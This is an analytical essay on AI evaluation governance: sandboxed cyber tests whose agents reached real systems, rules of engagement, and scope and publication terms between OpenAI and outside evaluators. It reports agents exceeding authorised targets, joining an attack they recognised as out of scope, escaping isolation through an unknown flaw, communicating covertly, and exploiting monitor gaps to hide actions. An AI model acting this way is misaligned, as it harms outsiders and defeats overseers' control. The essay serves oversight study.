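Nobody authorised an attack on an outsider in any of these tests. AISI authorised its agents to attack only the simulated networks, but it knowingly accepted some risk to outsiders when it connected agents with a hacking task to the internet. By Anthropic's account, nobody knowingly accepted that risk in Irregular's tests, because both companies thought the environment was sealed. Irregular's tests seem to have done more damage, since the agents got into real companies' systems.

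Even a careful agreement between an evaluator and a developer would not have made these attacks legitimate, because neither a minister nor a developer can consent on behalf of a volunteer who maintains free software. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

Human security testers have faced the same problem. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its defences, and two of the firm's employees entered a county courthouse at night. The sheriff arrested them because the building belonged to the county, which had not agreed to the test. The state court administration was not entitled to give permission on the county's behalf. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following January.

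### Rules of engagement

Security testers try to prevent disputes about what they were allowed to do by agreeing on written rules of engagement with their client before a test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology included a template in its 2008 guide to security testing. The template covers the systems that testers may attack, the schedule, the permitted methods, the people to contact and the criteria for halting the test. Testers can then do anything the rules permit without asking at each step, but anything else needs a new decision from someone entitled to make it.

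Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether an unreleased model can break into a fictional shipping firm's network. The evaluator and the developer might agree on the following rules.

| Subject | Rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 40 simulated machines and nothing else | A firewall blocks every other address |
| Names | No invented name may match a real company or website | Software checks the names before each batch of runs |
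| Times | 200 runs between Monday and Thursday, each up to 12 hours | The machines shut down automatically |
| Permissions | The agent may attack the targets and use listed tools, but may not open accounts, publish anything or contact anyone | The tools come from a copy inside the test network |
| Stop conditions | An attempt to reach an outside address, use of a credential the evaluator did not plant, or written doubt about whether a target is simulated | A monitor freezes the run until a person reviews it |
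| Contact | An engineer on call who can end every run, and a named person at the developer | Both answer a practice call before the first run |
| Outsiders | The evaluator informs anyone affected within 24 hours | The engineer on call is responsible |

On Tuesday night, one of the simulated machines crashes. The agent in run 57 cannot reach its target, so it searches for another way in and tries the website of a real shipping firm. The firewall blocks the connection and the monitor freezes the run. The engineer finds the crashed machine, repairs it, discards the run and tells the developer. Without the firewall, the agent might have broken into the real firm's systems before she looked at the alert.

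Real attackers use the internet, so an evaluator that always forbids internet access during tests may underestimate what a model can do and do less than its mandate requires. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access. Under rules of engagement, the evaluator would have to request that access separately, specifying which sites the agent needs and why. Storing a copy of the tools inside the test network provides much of the benefit, but it isn't completely safe. METR found that, before the Hugging Face attack, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages.

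Written rules restrain an AI agent less than they restrain a human tester, who risks prosecution and her career if she breaks them. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have used the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI's experience makes that less likely, because its prompt did list the permitted networks. METR also found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined in anyway. An evaluator should therefore tell the agent the rules but rely mainly on enforcement.

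### What the evaluators and developers changed

AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models while it investigated. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also giving its cyber ranges tighter network controls and live monitoring that can block actions, and it is checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI noted that it already used such network controls in all its other evaluations, but it had not applied them to the tests in which agents were learning to carry out attacks.

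Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, and that some of that training was still on hold at the end of August. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic then resumed testing with new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. It also added a test that recreates the original fault, a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

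Irregular disabled the scenario and has people read more of the transcripts. It plans to recheck invented names before each run, since someone can register a matching website at any time. It also plans to write down each test's set-up and assumptions with the client. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and emergency contacts with outside testers. Ordinary rules of engagement cover much the same subjects, which suggests that OpenAI's earlier arrangements had left some of them open.

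Most of this evidence comes from organisations describing their own fixes. AISI and Anthropic both said they intended to have METR independently review their incidents. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that misconfigurations were unacceptable with so much at stake, and called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

Good habits limited the damage in July. The maintainer read the code before accepting it, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. But both were outsiders who had never agreed to be the last safeguard against a government test. The evaluators' staff were also conscientious and reacted within minutes of the alert, but by then the agents had been active for days.

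Technical limits can also fail. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a flaw nobody knew about. But that took much more skill than using a connection someone had left open. On this evidence, a blocked connection protects outsiders better than an evaluator's good intentions, although someone still needs to check regularly that the block works and is strong enough for the latest model.

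### AI agents in evaluators' own work

Evaluators also use AI agents to analyse what they find. AISI used both automated scanning and expert reading to review its 122 runs. METR and Redwood relied on agents much more heavily in the Hugging Face inquiry, for which OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 70 working years to read them all. In their six days on site, the three researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often directed other agents, and spent roughly $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

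METR described three weaknesses in this method. The agents made mistakes and poor judgements that the researchers did not catch for some time, and there are probably others they never caught. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made its conduct look better than it was. Finally, they might have been deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, was also used in the analysis. The researchers did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have.

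The team checked what it could by hand, and METR thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation" and wrote that the team had missed important parts of the story until its third and last visit. The inquiry would have been impossible in six days without the agents, so the alternative to an uncertain account was hardly any account. METR described the weaknesses in detail, so readers can at least decide how much to trust each finding.

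Delegating work to an agent in this way can lead an evaluator to do less than its mandate requires or more than it allows. If the agent omits an important passage, the evaluation falls short without anyone having decided that it should. An agent with enough access can also overreach. At OpenAI, the researchers worked from data that the company handed over and could not search its systems directly. But an agent using an embedded evaluator's login could open personnel files or send a confidential document to an outside service while trying to answer a legitimate question.

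The threat of losing access would not deter the agent as it deters an evaluator, because the agent has no future access, licence or professional standing of its own to lose. The evaluator can lose all three through the agent's conduct, so it has good reason to supervise the agent. The agent's own restraint has to come from its training or from limits on what it can reach. Training worked in some of the 2026 incidents, such as when Anthropic's research model stopped its attack, and failed in others. Anthropic's audits had not predicted the failures, so an evaluator that knows less about the model can hardly expect to predict such failures.

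An evaluator could give its agents a read-only copy of the records within scope, block their internet access, and log every file they open. To measure what the agents miss, it could first have a person mark 20 important passages in a sample of transcripts. If the agents found only 15, they would probably be missing about a quarter of such passages elsewhere, though 20 is a small sample. If the company allowed it, the evaluator could also repeat the analysis with another developer's model, which might make different mistakes.

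## Agreements on scope between AI companies and embedded evaluators

An evaluator who wants to copy a company's records, or run another developer's model on them, needs permission in her scope agreement. The company has most of the say over the agreement's terms because it controls access. It can use them to keep evaluators to their task and protect its secrets, but also to withhold evidence they need for that task. OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026, and the talks and trials before them, provide the most detailed public record of how companies and evaluators set these limits.

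### What the companies want to protect

Anthropic and OpenAI mainly fear that an evaluator will take what she learns to a competitor. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*, companies and evaluators were discussing two precautions in October 2026. Company employees could observe embedded teams at work, and companies could bar evaluators from embedding at two companies at once.

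An observer can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but not from remembering what was on it. The observer also learns which problems she is investigating. A ban on working inside two companies at once stops applying once she leaves the first, so it would protect secrets better if a waiting period followed. The ban also has a drawback for safety, because someone who has worked inside two companies is well placed to notice that one has unusually weak monitoring.

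The companies also wanted control over publication. In September, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, although Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, because evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

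A company that can redact confidential information and decide what counts as confidential can control what evaluators publish, even without the right to approve the rest. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. A person familiar with past dealings said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, a company might reward a model during training for finishing tasks quickly, and the model might learn to hide its mistakes. The exact reward would interest a competitor and would also be the best evidence of what had gone wrong.

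The Financial Express opinion article *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes that companies may correct errors and identify security risks, but that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm. The evaluator would still publish her conclusion, explain any redactions and report whether there was a serious disagreement. This would prevent a company from using security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing finding. The reviewer would need similar authority over trade secrets, though, because companies could otherwise cite those instead.

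### The METR and Redwood pilot

METR and Redwood had already worked under escort and on company devices when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. The broadcaster CNA reported in October that their two researchers had found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have exploited one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

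The escorts and devices therefore did not stop the researchers from finding serious faults. The terms on publication did more to limit what the public learned. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future.

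OpenAI had a good reason to keep some details private, because describing an unfixed vulnerability would help an attacker. That reason becomes weaker once the vulnerability is fixed, and it never applied to the fact that OpenAI had redacted something. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The fixes fell outside their assessment, which covered the system only up to 21 July.

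### Claims, models and periods

Apollo Research has more freedom to publish under its agreement with OpenAI. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026), Apollo announced that six people would work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access".

The scope starts from Apollo Research's four claims about whether models subvert their developers' control, but weakens two of them. Apollo originally wanted developers to be able to claim that, based on strong tests, a model has no propensity for subversion. OpenAI's version, which Mowshowitz quotes, is that strong tests do not elicit subversion. A model that has the propensity could still satisfy OpenAI's wording if it recognised the tests and behaved well during them. This could well happen, since earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated.

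Apollo had also wanted developers to be able to claim that they would detect subversive reasoning. The November version only requires the reasoning to be detectable. A person who read the model's reasoning might recognise subversion at once, but the company would not detect it unless a monitor covered the right system and somebody acted on the alert. The new wording may make little difference in practice, because OpenAI also asked Apollo to assess whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour. It is unclear who proposed the change, and Apollo's announcement also uses "detectable".

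Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, recommended that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's claims about safety. This helps to restrain evaluators, because they have to connect each request to one of the claims. An evaluator testing a claim about subversion, for example, could not easily justify asking for OpenAI's pricing plans. But some claims justify very wide access. To support the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo has to look almost everywhere an attempt could have happened, although finding one attempt would be enough to refute it.

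OpenAI also limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims, specific models and specific evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Suppose OpenAI's staff had used a model for 12 months and the agreement covered three of those months. If the model had attempted subversion once, with equal probability at any time, there would be a 75% chance that the attempt fell outside the covered period. Apollo could then truthfully report that it had found no attempt in those three months, but this would be weak evidence that none had occurred in the full 12.

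Evaluators may not know at the start which records they need. OpenAI planned two days on site for the Hugging Face inquiry. Reuters reported that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. If the first plan had been final, they would have had to write their report without those transcripts. A scope agreement should therefore include a way to extend the time on site or add records if the first ones are incomplete.

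### Systems, staff and supervision

Apollo Research can examine relevant code and datasets and send queries to checkpoints. It can also study the results of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for its responses. These results include the rewards and any available record of the model's reasoning. This access covers much of what Apollo has said an assessment of a training run can examine. Apollo also listed how the developer responded to warning signs, but some of that evidence is likely to be in employee messages, which Apollo can't read. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors had access to OpenAI's Slack, its internal messaging system, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

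OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise will be hard to enforce because the same information could be both embarrassing and commercially valuable. For example, OpenAI could withhold a record of how a model learned to deceive people and truthfully say it was protecting the record's commercial value.

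OpenAI also selects the employees with whom Apollo may discuss confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names. Von Arx argued that employees help outside researchers discover what they have missed. Suppose 200 people worked on a model, five of them know about a problem, and the company authorises 20 at random. There is a 59% chance that none of the five is authorised. The evaluators' chances of reaching one of them would improve if the company chose the people closest to the work, and fall if it chose those most likely to defend the company.

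Infobae reports that Apollo's team must work on OpenAI's equipment and that formal conversations must be on record. Company equipment makes it easier to check what an evaluator opened and stop her from removing files. The record of conversations can also protect her if someone accuses her of asking about unrelated secrets. But employees who disagree with their managers may say less on the record.

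If the main danger is a leak to a competitor, limits on taking information away seem to harm an evaluation less than limits on what evaluators can see. METR and Redwood found serious vulnerabilities while using company devices, but an evaluator who cannot see a relevant document may be unable to test a claim. Companies could therefore rely more on supervised equipment, logs and waiting periods, and allow wider access on site. They would still have some reason to withhold a secret that an evaluator could easily remember and a competitor could easily use.

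### Redaction, publication and the right to disclose limits

Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged subversion and one on the other three claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

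Readers may therefore have to accept some conclusions on trust. Apollo Research's norms give them some reason to do so. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from its evaluation, refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and tries to share sensitive information with as few people as practical. These rules address bias and leaks, but Apollo enforces them itself, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence will struggle to tell whether it has followed them.

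Apollo considers "meta-transparency", the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, essential to the pilot. METR and Redwood lacked part of this right in the summer, since they could not disclose redactions on their own. Apollo's terms give OpenAI a reason to be generous, because a published statement that the evaluators could not assess a claim would embarrass OpenAI. This incentive depends on readers noticing the statement and treating it as a failure to answer the question.

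The pilot still gives Apollo less than it asked for. In late September, Apollo Research argued that external testing needed access equivalent to an employee's. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* says this includes all useful data, logs and documentation, even where a developer might want to hide something unfavourable. John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade Research, said that when evaluators test whether a model resists being shut down, only someone with access to the training records can tell whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. The table compares Apollo's position in September with the agreement.

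| Subject | What Apollo wanted in September | What it obtained in November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as an employee's, across training, evaluation and deployment | Relevant information on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff | The same as an employee's access | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Unfavourable records | Access to them | No withholding merely because they are unfavourable, but other grounds remain |
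| Resources | Enough to make the assessment meaningful | Six people for four months |
| Publication | Public assessments of safety claims | Two public reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain |

In the pilot, Apollo accepted less access than its September principles required, although it had called those principles a minimal starting point. It described the pilot as a first step towards broader rights. Accepting the pilot was reasonable, because refusing would have left outsiders with no new evidence, and Apollo had kept the right to explain what was missing. The decision would be harder to defend if later agreements treated the pilot's limits as normal.

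Apollo also worried in September that findings might have little influence on development decisions. Better access would not solve this, because a company could let evaluators see everything, publish their criticism and continue as planned.

### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

OpenAI instead limited METR's search for misaligned behaviour to one training run, its largest reinforcement learning run so far. The search includes failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Within that run and the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of the model's behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of the monitoring system.

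It is easy to check whether METR has stayed within a limit to one chosen run, since each record either comes from that run or does not. Checking whether one of Apollo's requests is relevant to subversion takes more expertise. But METR's freedom to choose its own questions will not help it find a problem in a different run. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

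Transluce has a narrower task. According to ITPro, it will look for gaps or possible improvements in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training. It has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce pointed out at the start that this was not comparable to an employee's access. Limited access may be enough for a question this narrow, as long as nobody presents the answer as a judgement on OpenAI's safety as a whole.

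Goodfire has the least clearly defined terms. It will have what it calls "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems, and will monitor training, correct unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

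Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for dictating different terms to each assessor. OpenAI says access depends on what each evaluation needs. This is sensible, because a review of tests requires different records from a search for deception. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, similarly accepts that evaluators in different positions will have different disclosure norms. But some problems may fall between the four scopes and go unnoticed. Suppose Apollo noticed a suspicious pattern in a model that METR was not examining, and METR had seen the same pattern in its training run. If confidentiality rules kept them from comparing notes, each might dismiss its own finding as an accident.

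### Evidence outside the scope

An evaluator may come across important evidence outside her scope, for example when an employee approaches her in a corridor or an engineer mentions a fault in a system that nobody asked her to examine. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally.

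This rule prevents careless disclosures and keeps evaluators from becoming a channel for unrelated complaints about the company. But an employee who wants to report that her manager ignored a warning has to let the company know she is contacting the evaluators before she can explain why. Some employees will say nothing instead. The evaluators may never learn that those employees had something to report, and so may be unable to list the missing information among the limits of their work.

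Apollo also cannot publish information based on its discussions with approved employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the missing attestation limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for nine days. If the monitoring records were within scope, Apollo could check the dates and publish the finding. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the gap. Requiring confirmation is reasonable when an employee may have misremembered, but OpenAI would be deciding whether to confirm an allegation against itself. Apollo could use its right to disclose a refusal to warn readers that something was missing, even if it could not tell them about the nine days.

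Since 2017, the international ethics code for accountants has gone further by including duties concerning non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR). An auditor who comes across a breach or suspected breach of law must find out enough to understand it, raise it with the client's management and, where appropriate, its board, and advise them to correct it. If their response is inadequate, she has to consider further steps, which can include resigning or telling a public authority, even when no law requires her to report. Under the code, such a disclosure does not breach confidentiality if made in good faith. If she has reason to believe that an imminent breach would cause substantial harm to the public, she may go to the authority immediately.

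These duties cover only matters that an auditor encounters during her work, and they exclude matters that are clearly inconsequential. They do not require her to know more law than her engagement needs. She can therefore report a serious problem without adding a new investigation to her mandate.

Under both sets of rules, the company being examined usually hears about a problem first. If it does nothing, the accountants' code allows the auditor to take the evidence to an authority, while Apollo's published disclosure terms allow it to tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something. One weakness of the accountants' approach is that the American accountants' institute, when it wrote its own version, left out permission to inform an authority without the client's consent. Another is that NOCLAR depends on a breach of law, and a model that deceives its monitors may not break any.

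A scope agreement could adapt the accountants' rules to cover serious dangers as well as crimes. An evaluator who found either outside her scope would write down what she had seen, stop investigating it and tell a named person at the company within a day. If nobody responded within a week, she could tell the board. If the danger was imminent, she could tell a public authority named in the agreement. This would let her act on the evidence without deciding alone that her mandate had expanded.

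### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak and OpenAI disagree about why it dismissed him. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the dismissal was over how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or done. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

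Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied sharing any. Wang said the dismissals would make other employees afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with external researchers and to preserve open discussion between them and its staff.

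Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. OpenAI also said their misconduct went beyond this sharing. On 9 October, its research leaders said an investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that they denied the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models, and promised to continue working with outside assessors.

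Without the messages or the results of the investigation, an outsider cannot tell which account is right. Both may be partly right, because a company can have a genuine rule about confidential information and still enforce it more strictly against its critics. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel records, but its silence about the details leaves other employees unsure what they are allowed to tell an evaluator.

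Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR the next month, though its scope was narrower than METR wanted. The effect on employees is harder to observe. An approved employee who remembers the dismissals may answer only the exact question an evaluator asks, and the evaluator will not know what he left out.

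A company could reduce this uncertainty by giving each contact person a written mandate. It might allow them to discuss any record within the evaluator's scope, require them to ask before sharing anything else, and rule out punishment for any disclosure they report promptly. OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were already clear. If so, it could publish the parts that cover conversations with evaluators without revealing anything about the three researchers.

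### The December dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo and OpenAI still disagreed about the meaning of their agreement in early December, when Apollo's Alex Meinke and OpenAI's Mark Chen argued about it in public. Meinke said OpenAI had reduced the scope to a single part of training, reinforcement learning. Chen replied that evaluators had OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, as well as transcripts, monitors and contact with staff. According to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the material amounted to the full training history of an advanced model called GPT-Next.

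Meinke and Chen may have been describing the same records. OpenAI's largest run could contain an enormous amount of material and still be too narrow for Apollo's task. Apollo could use it to help judge whether training had rewarded subversion in that model, but would learn little about whether other models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Infobae reports that outside experts told TechCrunch the restriction would prevent Apollo from making a credible judgement. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

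The November announcement partly supports Meinke. OpenAI had promised access to "selected public and unreleased models" in the first stage, so an offer covering a single model would be narrower, although "selected" leaves OpenAI some discretion. Chen's best defence is that he was describing only the initial access. Apollo is to assess the four claims in two stages, and OpenAI may have planned to start with one run and widen the scope later. OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement it considered inaccurate.

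Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were open. Public complaints can be a bargaining tactic, and a developer that expects them may become more guarded. But Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work in public, and if it had waited until its final report, outsiders would have learned about the disagreement too late to affect the evaluation. OpenAI itself had said in September that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and the November agreement evidently left part of that unsettled.

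Korbak, who by then had left OpenAI, thought embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access, as opposed to "being hired to do a specific job". He is right that people with a narrow job will miss problems outside it. But without a specific job, an evaluator has no mandate that anyone can hold her to, and the company has more reason to fear how she will use its secrets. Giving her wide access to answer a specific question would better address both his concern and these.

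If OpenAI alone decides which evidence bears on the question, it can narrow Apollo's task without changing the agreement, but if Apollo alone decides, it could argue that almost any record might contain a sign of subversion. Apollo could instead decide what evidence each claim requires, and OpenAI could decide how Apollo can examine it safely. If OpenAI refused to provide a record, it would have to offer another way to answer the same question, as states must when they restrict chemical weapons inspectors' access. An engineer who was trusted by both sides and had agreed to keep OpenAI's secrets could settle the remaining disputes within a few days.

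So far Apollo can only negotiate, complain in public or report what it could not assess. Infobae found no date for Apollo's final report. If the talks fail and Apollo has to leave some of the claims unresolved, readers will learn much more about the limits of the evaluation than about whether OpenAI's models try to subvert control.

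## Laws and institutions that hold auditors to their task

Apollo had to agree on the scope of its work with the company it was examining. Many auditors in older fields do not, because a legislature, regulator or court sets their task and can correct them if they stray from it. Some of the people who designed these arrangements wanted to keep auditors away from subjects that belonged to elected politicians, but more of them feared that auditors would do too little because they did not want to lose a client.

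### A legal limit on subject

The UK's Comptroller and Auditor General heads the National Audit Office, which examines central government's spending for Parliament. The *National Audit Act 1983* allows the Comptroller to examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources, but does not entitle the Comptroller "to question the merits of the policy objectives" of that department. A department's policy includes any government policy that relates to its functions, so the limit also covers aims that the Treasury or the prime minister chose for it.

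The limit keeps the office out of party politics. An auditor who called a policy pointless would be siding with the opposition, and the government's supporters might then distrust the office's work on the accounts too. Within the limit, the Comptroller decides whether, when and how many of these examinations to carry out, according to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016).

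In practice, the office takes the government's aim as given and examines how the money was spent. In June 2018 it reported on Universal Credit, a scheme to merge six benefits into one. It concluded that the scheme had not delivered value for money and might never do so, but gave no opinion on whether merging the benefits was a good idea. When the work and pensions secretary, Esther McVey, told MPs that the office wanted the scheme to go faster, the Comptroller published a letter correcting her, and she apologised to the House of Commons. His letter pointed out that her officials had agreed the report before publication. At that step, officials can object if a draft strays into policy, but they can also argue for milder wording.

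The National Audit Office sometimes publishes the facts on more divisive subjects without giving an opinion on them. Its *Who we are* describes these reports as a response to concerns about emerging spending issues. In 2024, for example, the office set out what the government had agreed to pay under its plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, including £370 million for Rwanda's development, without judging whether the plan was worth the money.

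The limit is hardest to apply to effectiveness, because an auditor cannot judge whether a programme worked without deciding what it was for. *The National Audit Office and Privatisation*, a 1991 article, describes this tension in the office's reports on the sale of state companies. Suppose the government sells a company for £2 billion and its shares are worth £3 billion the next day. The auditor can report that the department could have charged more. Ministers may reply that they set a low price to encourage ordinary people to own shares. The auditor can then count how many people bought and kept shares, but cannot say that the aim was not worth £1 billion, so a department can defend some failures by describing them as policy.

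The main check on the office is the Public Accounts Commission, a group of MPs. The *2025 Value for Money Governance Review* (2026) by Crowe, an accounting firm, explains that the Commission sets the office's budget, appoints most of the outside members of its board and holds two or three public hearings with it a year. The Commission could respond to overreach, but the departments can't, because they have no way to replace the office after a critical report and Parliament funds most of its audit work directly. An AI developer has much more power over an evaluator whose report it dislikes.

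A legislature could set a similar limit for AI evaluators by letting them judge whether a company had kept to its safety thresholds, but not whether the thresholds were right. This would keep evaluators out of political arguments about how much risk to accept. The limit would make sense only if a legislature or regulator had set the thresholds, because companies have no claim to this kind of deference, just as they have none under Thayer's rule.

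### Separating audits from advice and rules

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which prohibits accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. The prohibited services include bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial systems. The ban prevents a firm from checking its own work and from going easy on a client to protect consulting fees. But companies that need these services have to pay a second firm to learn their systems from scratch. The ban may also have achieved less than Congress hoped, since DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between consulting fees and auditors' warnings about struggling clients.

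Other laws keep investigators from writing the rules. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but only regulators and Congress can make them binding. An investigator who wrote the rules would have to judge their own work after each crash, and might be tempted to blame the pilot instead. The separation also stops the Board from gradually taking over the regulators' work.

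The drawback is that the Board's recommendations can take decades to carry out. It first recommended automatic systems to stop trains before a collision in 1969. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020. An AI evaluator without regulatory powers could wait as long for a developer to fix a fault, and AI systems change much faster than railways. Publishing the recommendations with a deadline for a reply would at least make the delay visible.

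### Inspection and peer review

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. It sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States and can fine firms or bar them from auditing those companies. Each year its inspectors visit every firm with more than 100 such clients, and they visit smaller firms at least every three years. They select some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and assess whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. The PCAOB reported that the evidence fell short in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates probably overstate the problem, because the inspectors choose many audits for their higher risk. An audit can also lack evidence even when the accounts are correct.

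In 2016, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux tested whether the prospect of inspection changes auditors' work. Some governments had refused to let PCAOB inspectors into their countries, so he could compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with those who did not. Auditors who faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ from the rest in other ways, but this is better evidence than most professions have about how well their own oversight works.

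Inspection of this kind mainly prevents under-reach. An inspector can easily spot a missing test, but has little reason to penalise an auditor for running too many. Auditors who fear inspection may therefore do unnecessary work, as seems to have happened when regulators demanded more of English council audits. Inspection also drives out small firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted more than 600 small auditors that left the American market for listed companies between 2001 and 2008. Those firms had done poorer work on average, so investors may have gained. So few organisations evaluate AI that losing three or four could leave some kinds of test to one group.

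The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), appointing its members and approving its budget and standards. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that had made PCAOB members hard to dismiss, and the SEC has since replaced the board's leaders more than once. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The provision was removed in the Senate, but that July the PCAOB's chair resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC appointed a new chair and several new members in January 2026. The PCAOB has kept its legal powers, but a government could still reduce inspections through appointments and budgets.

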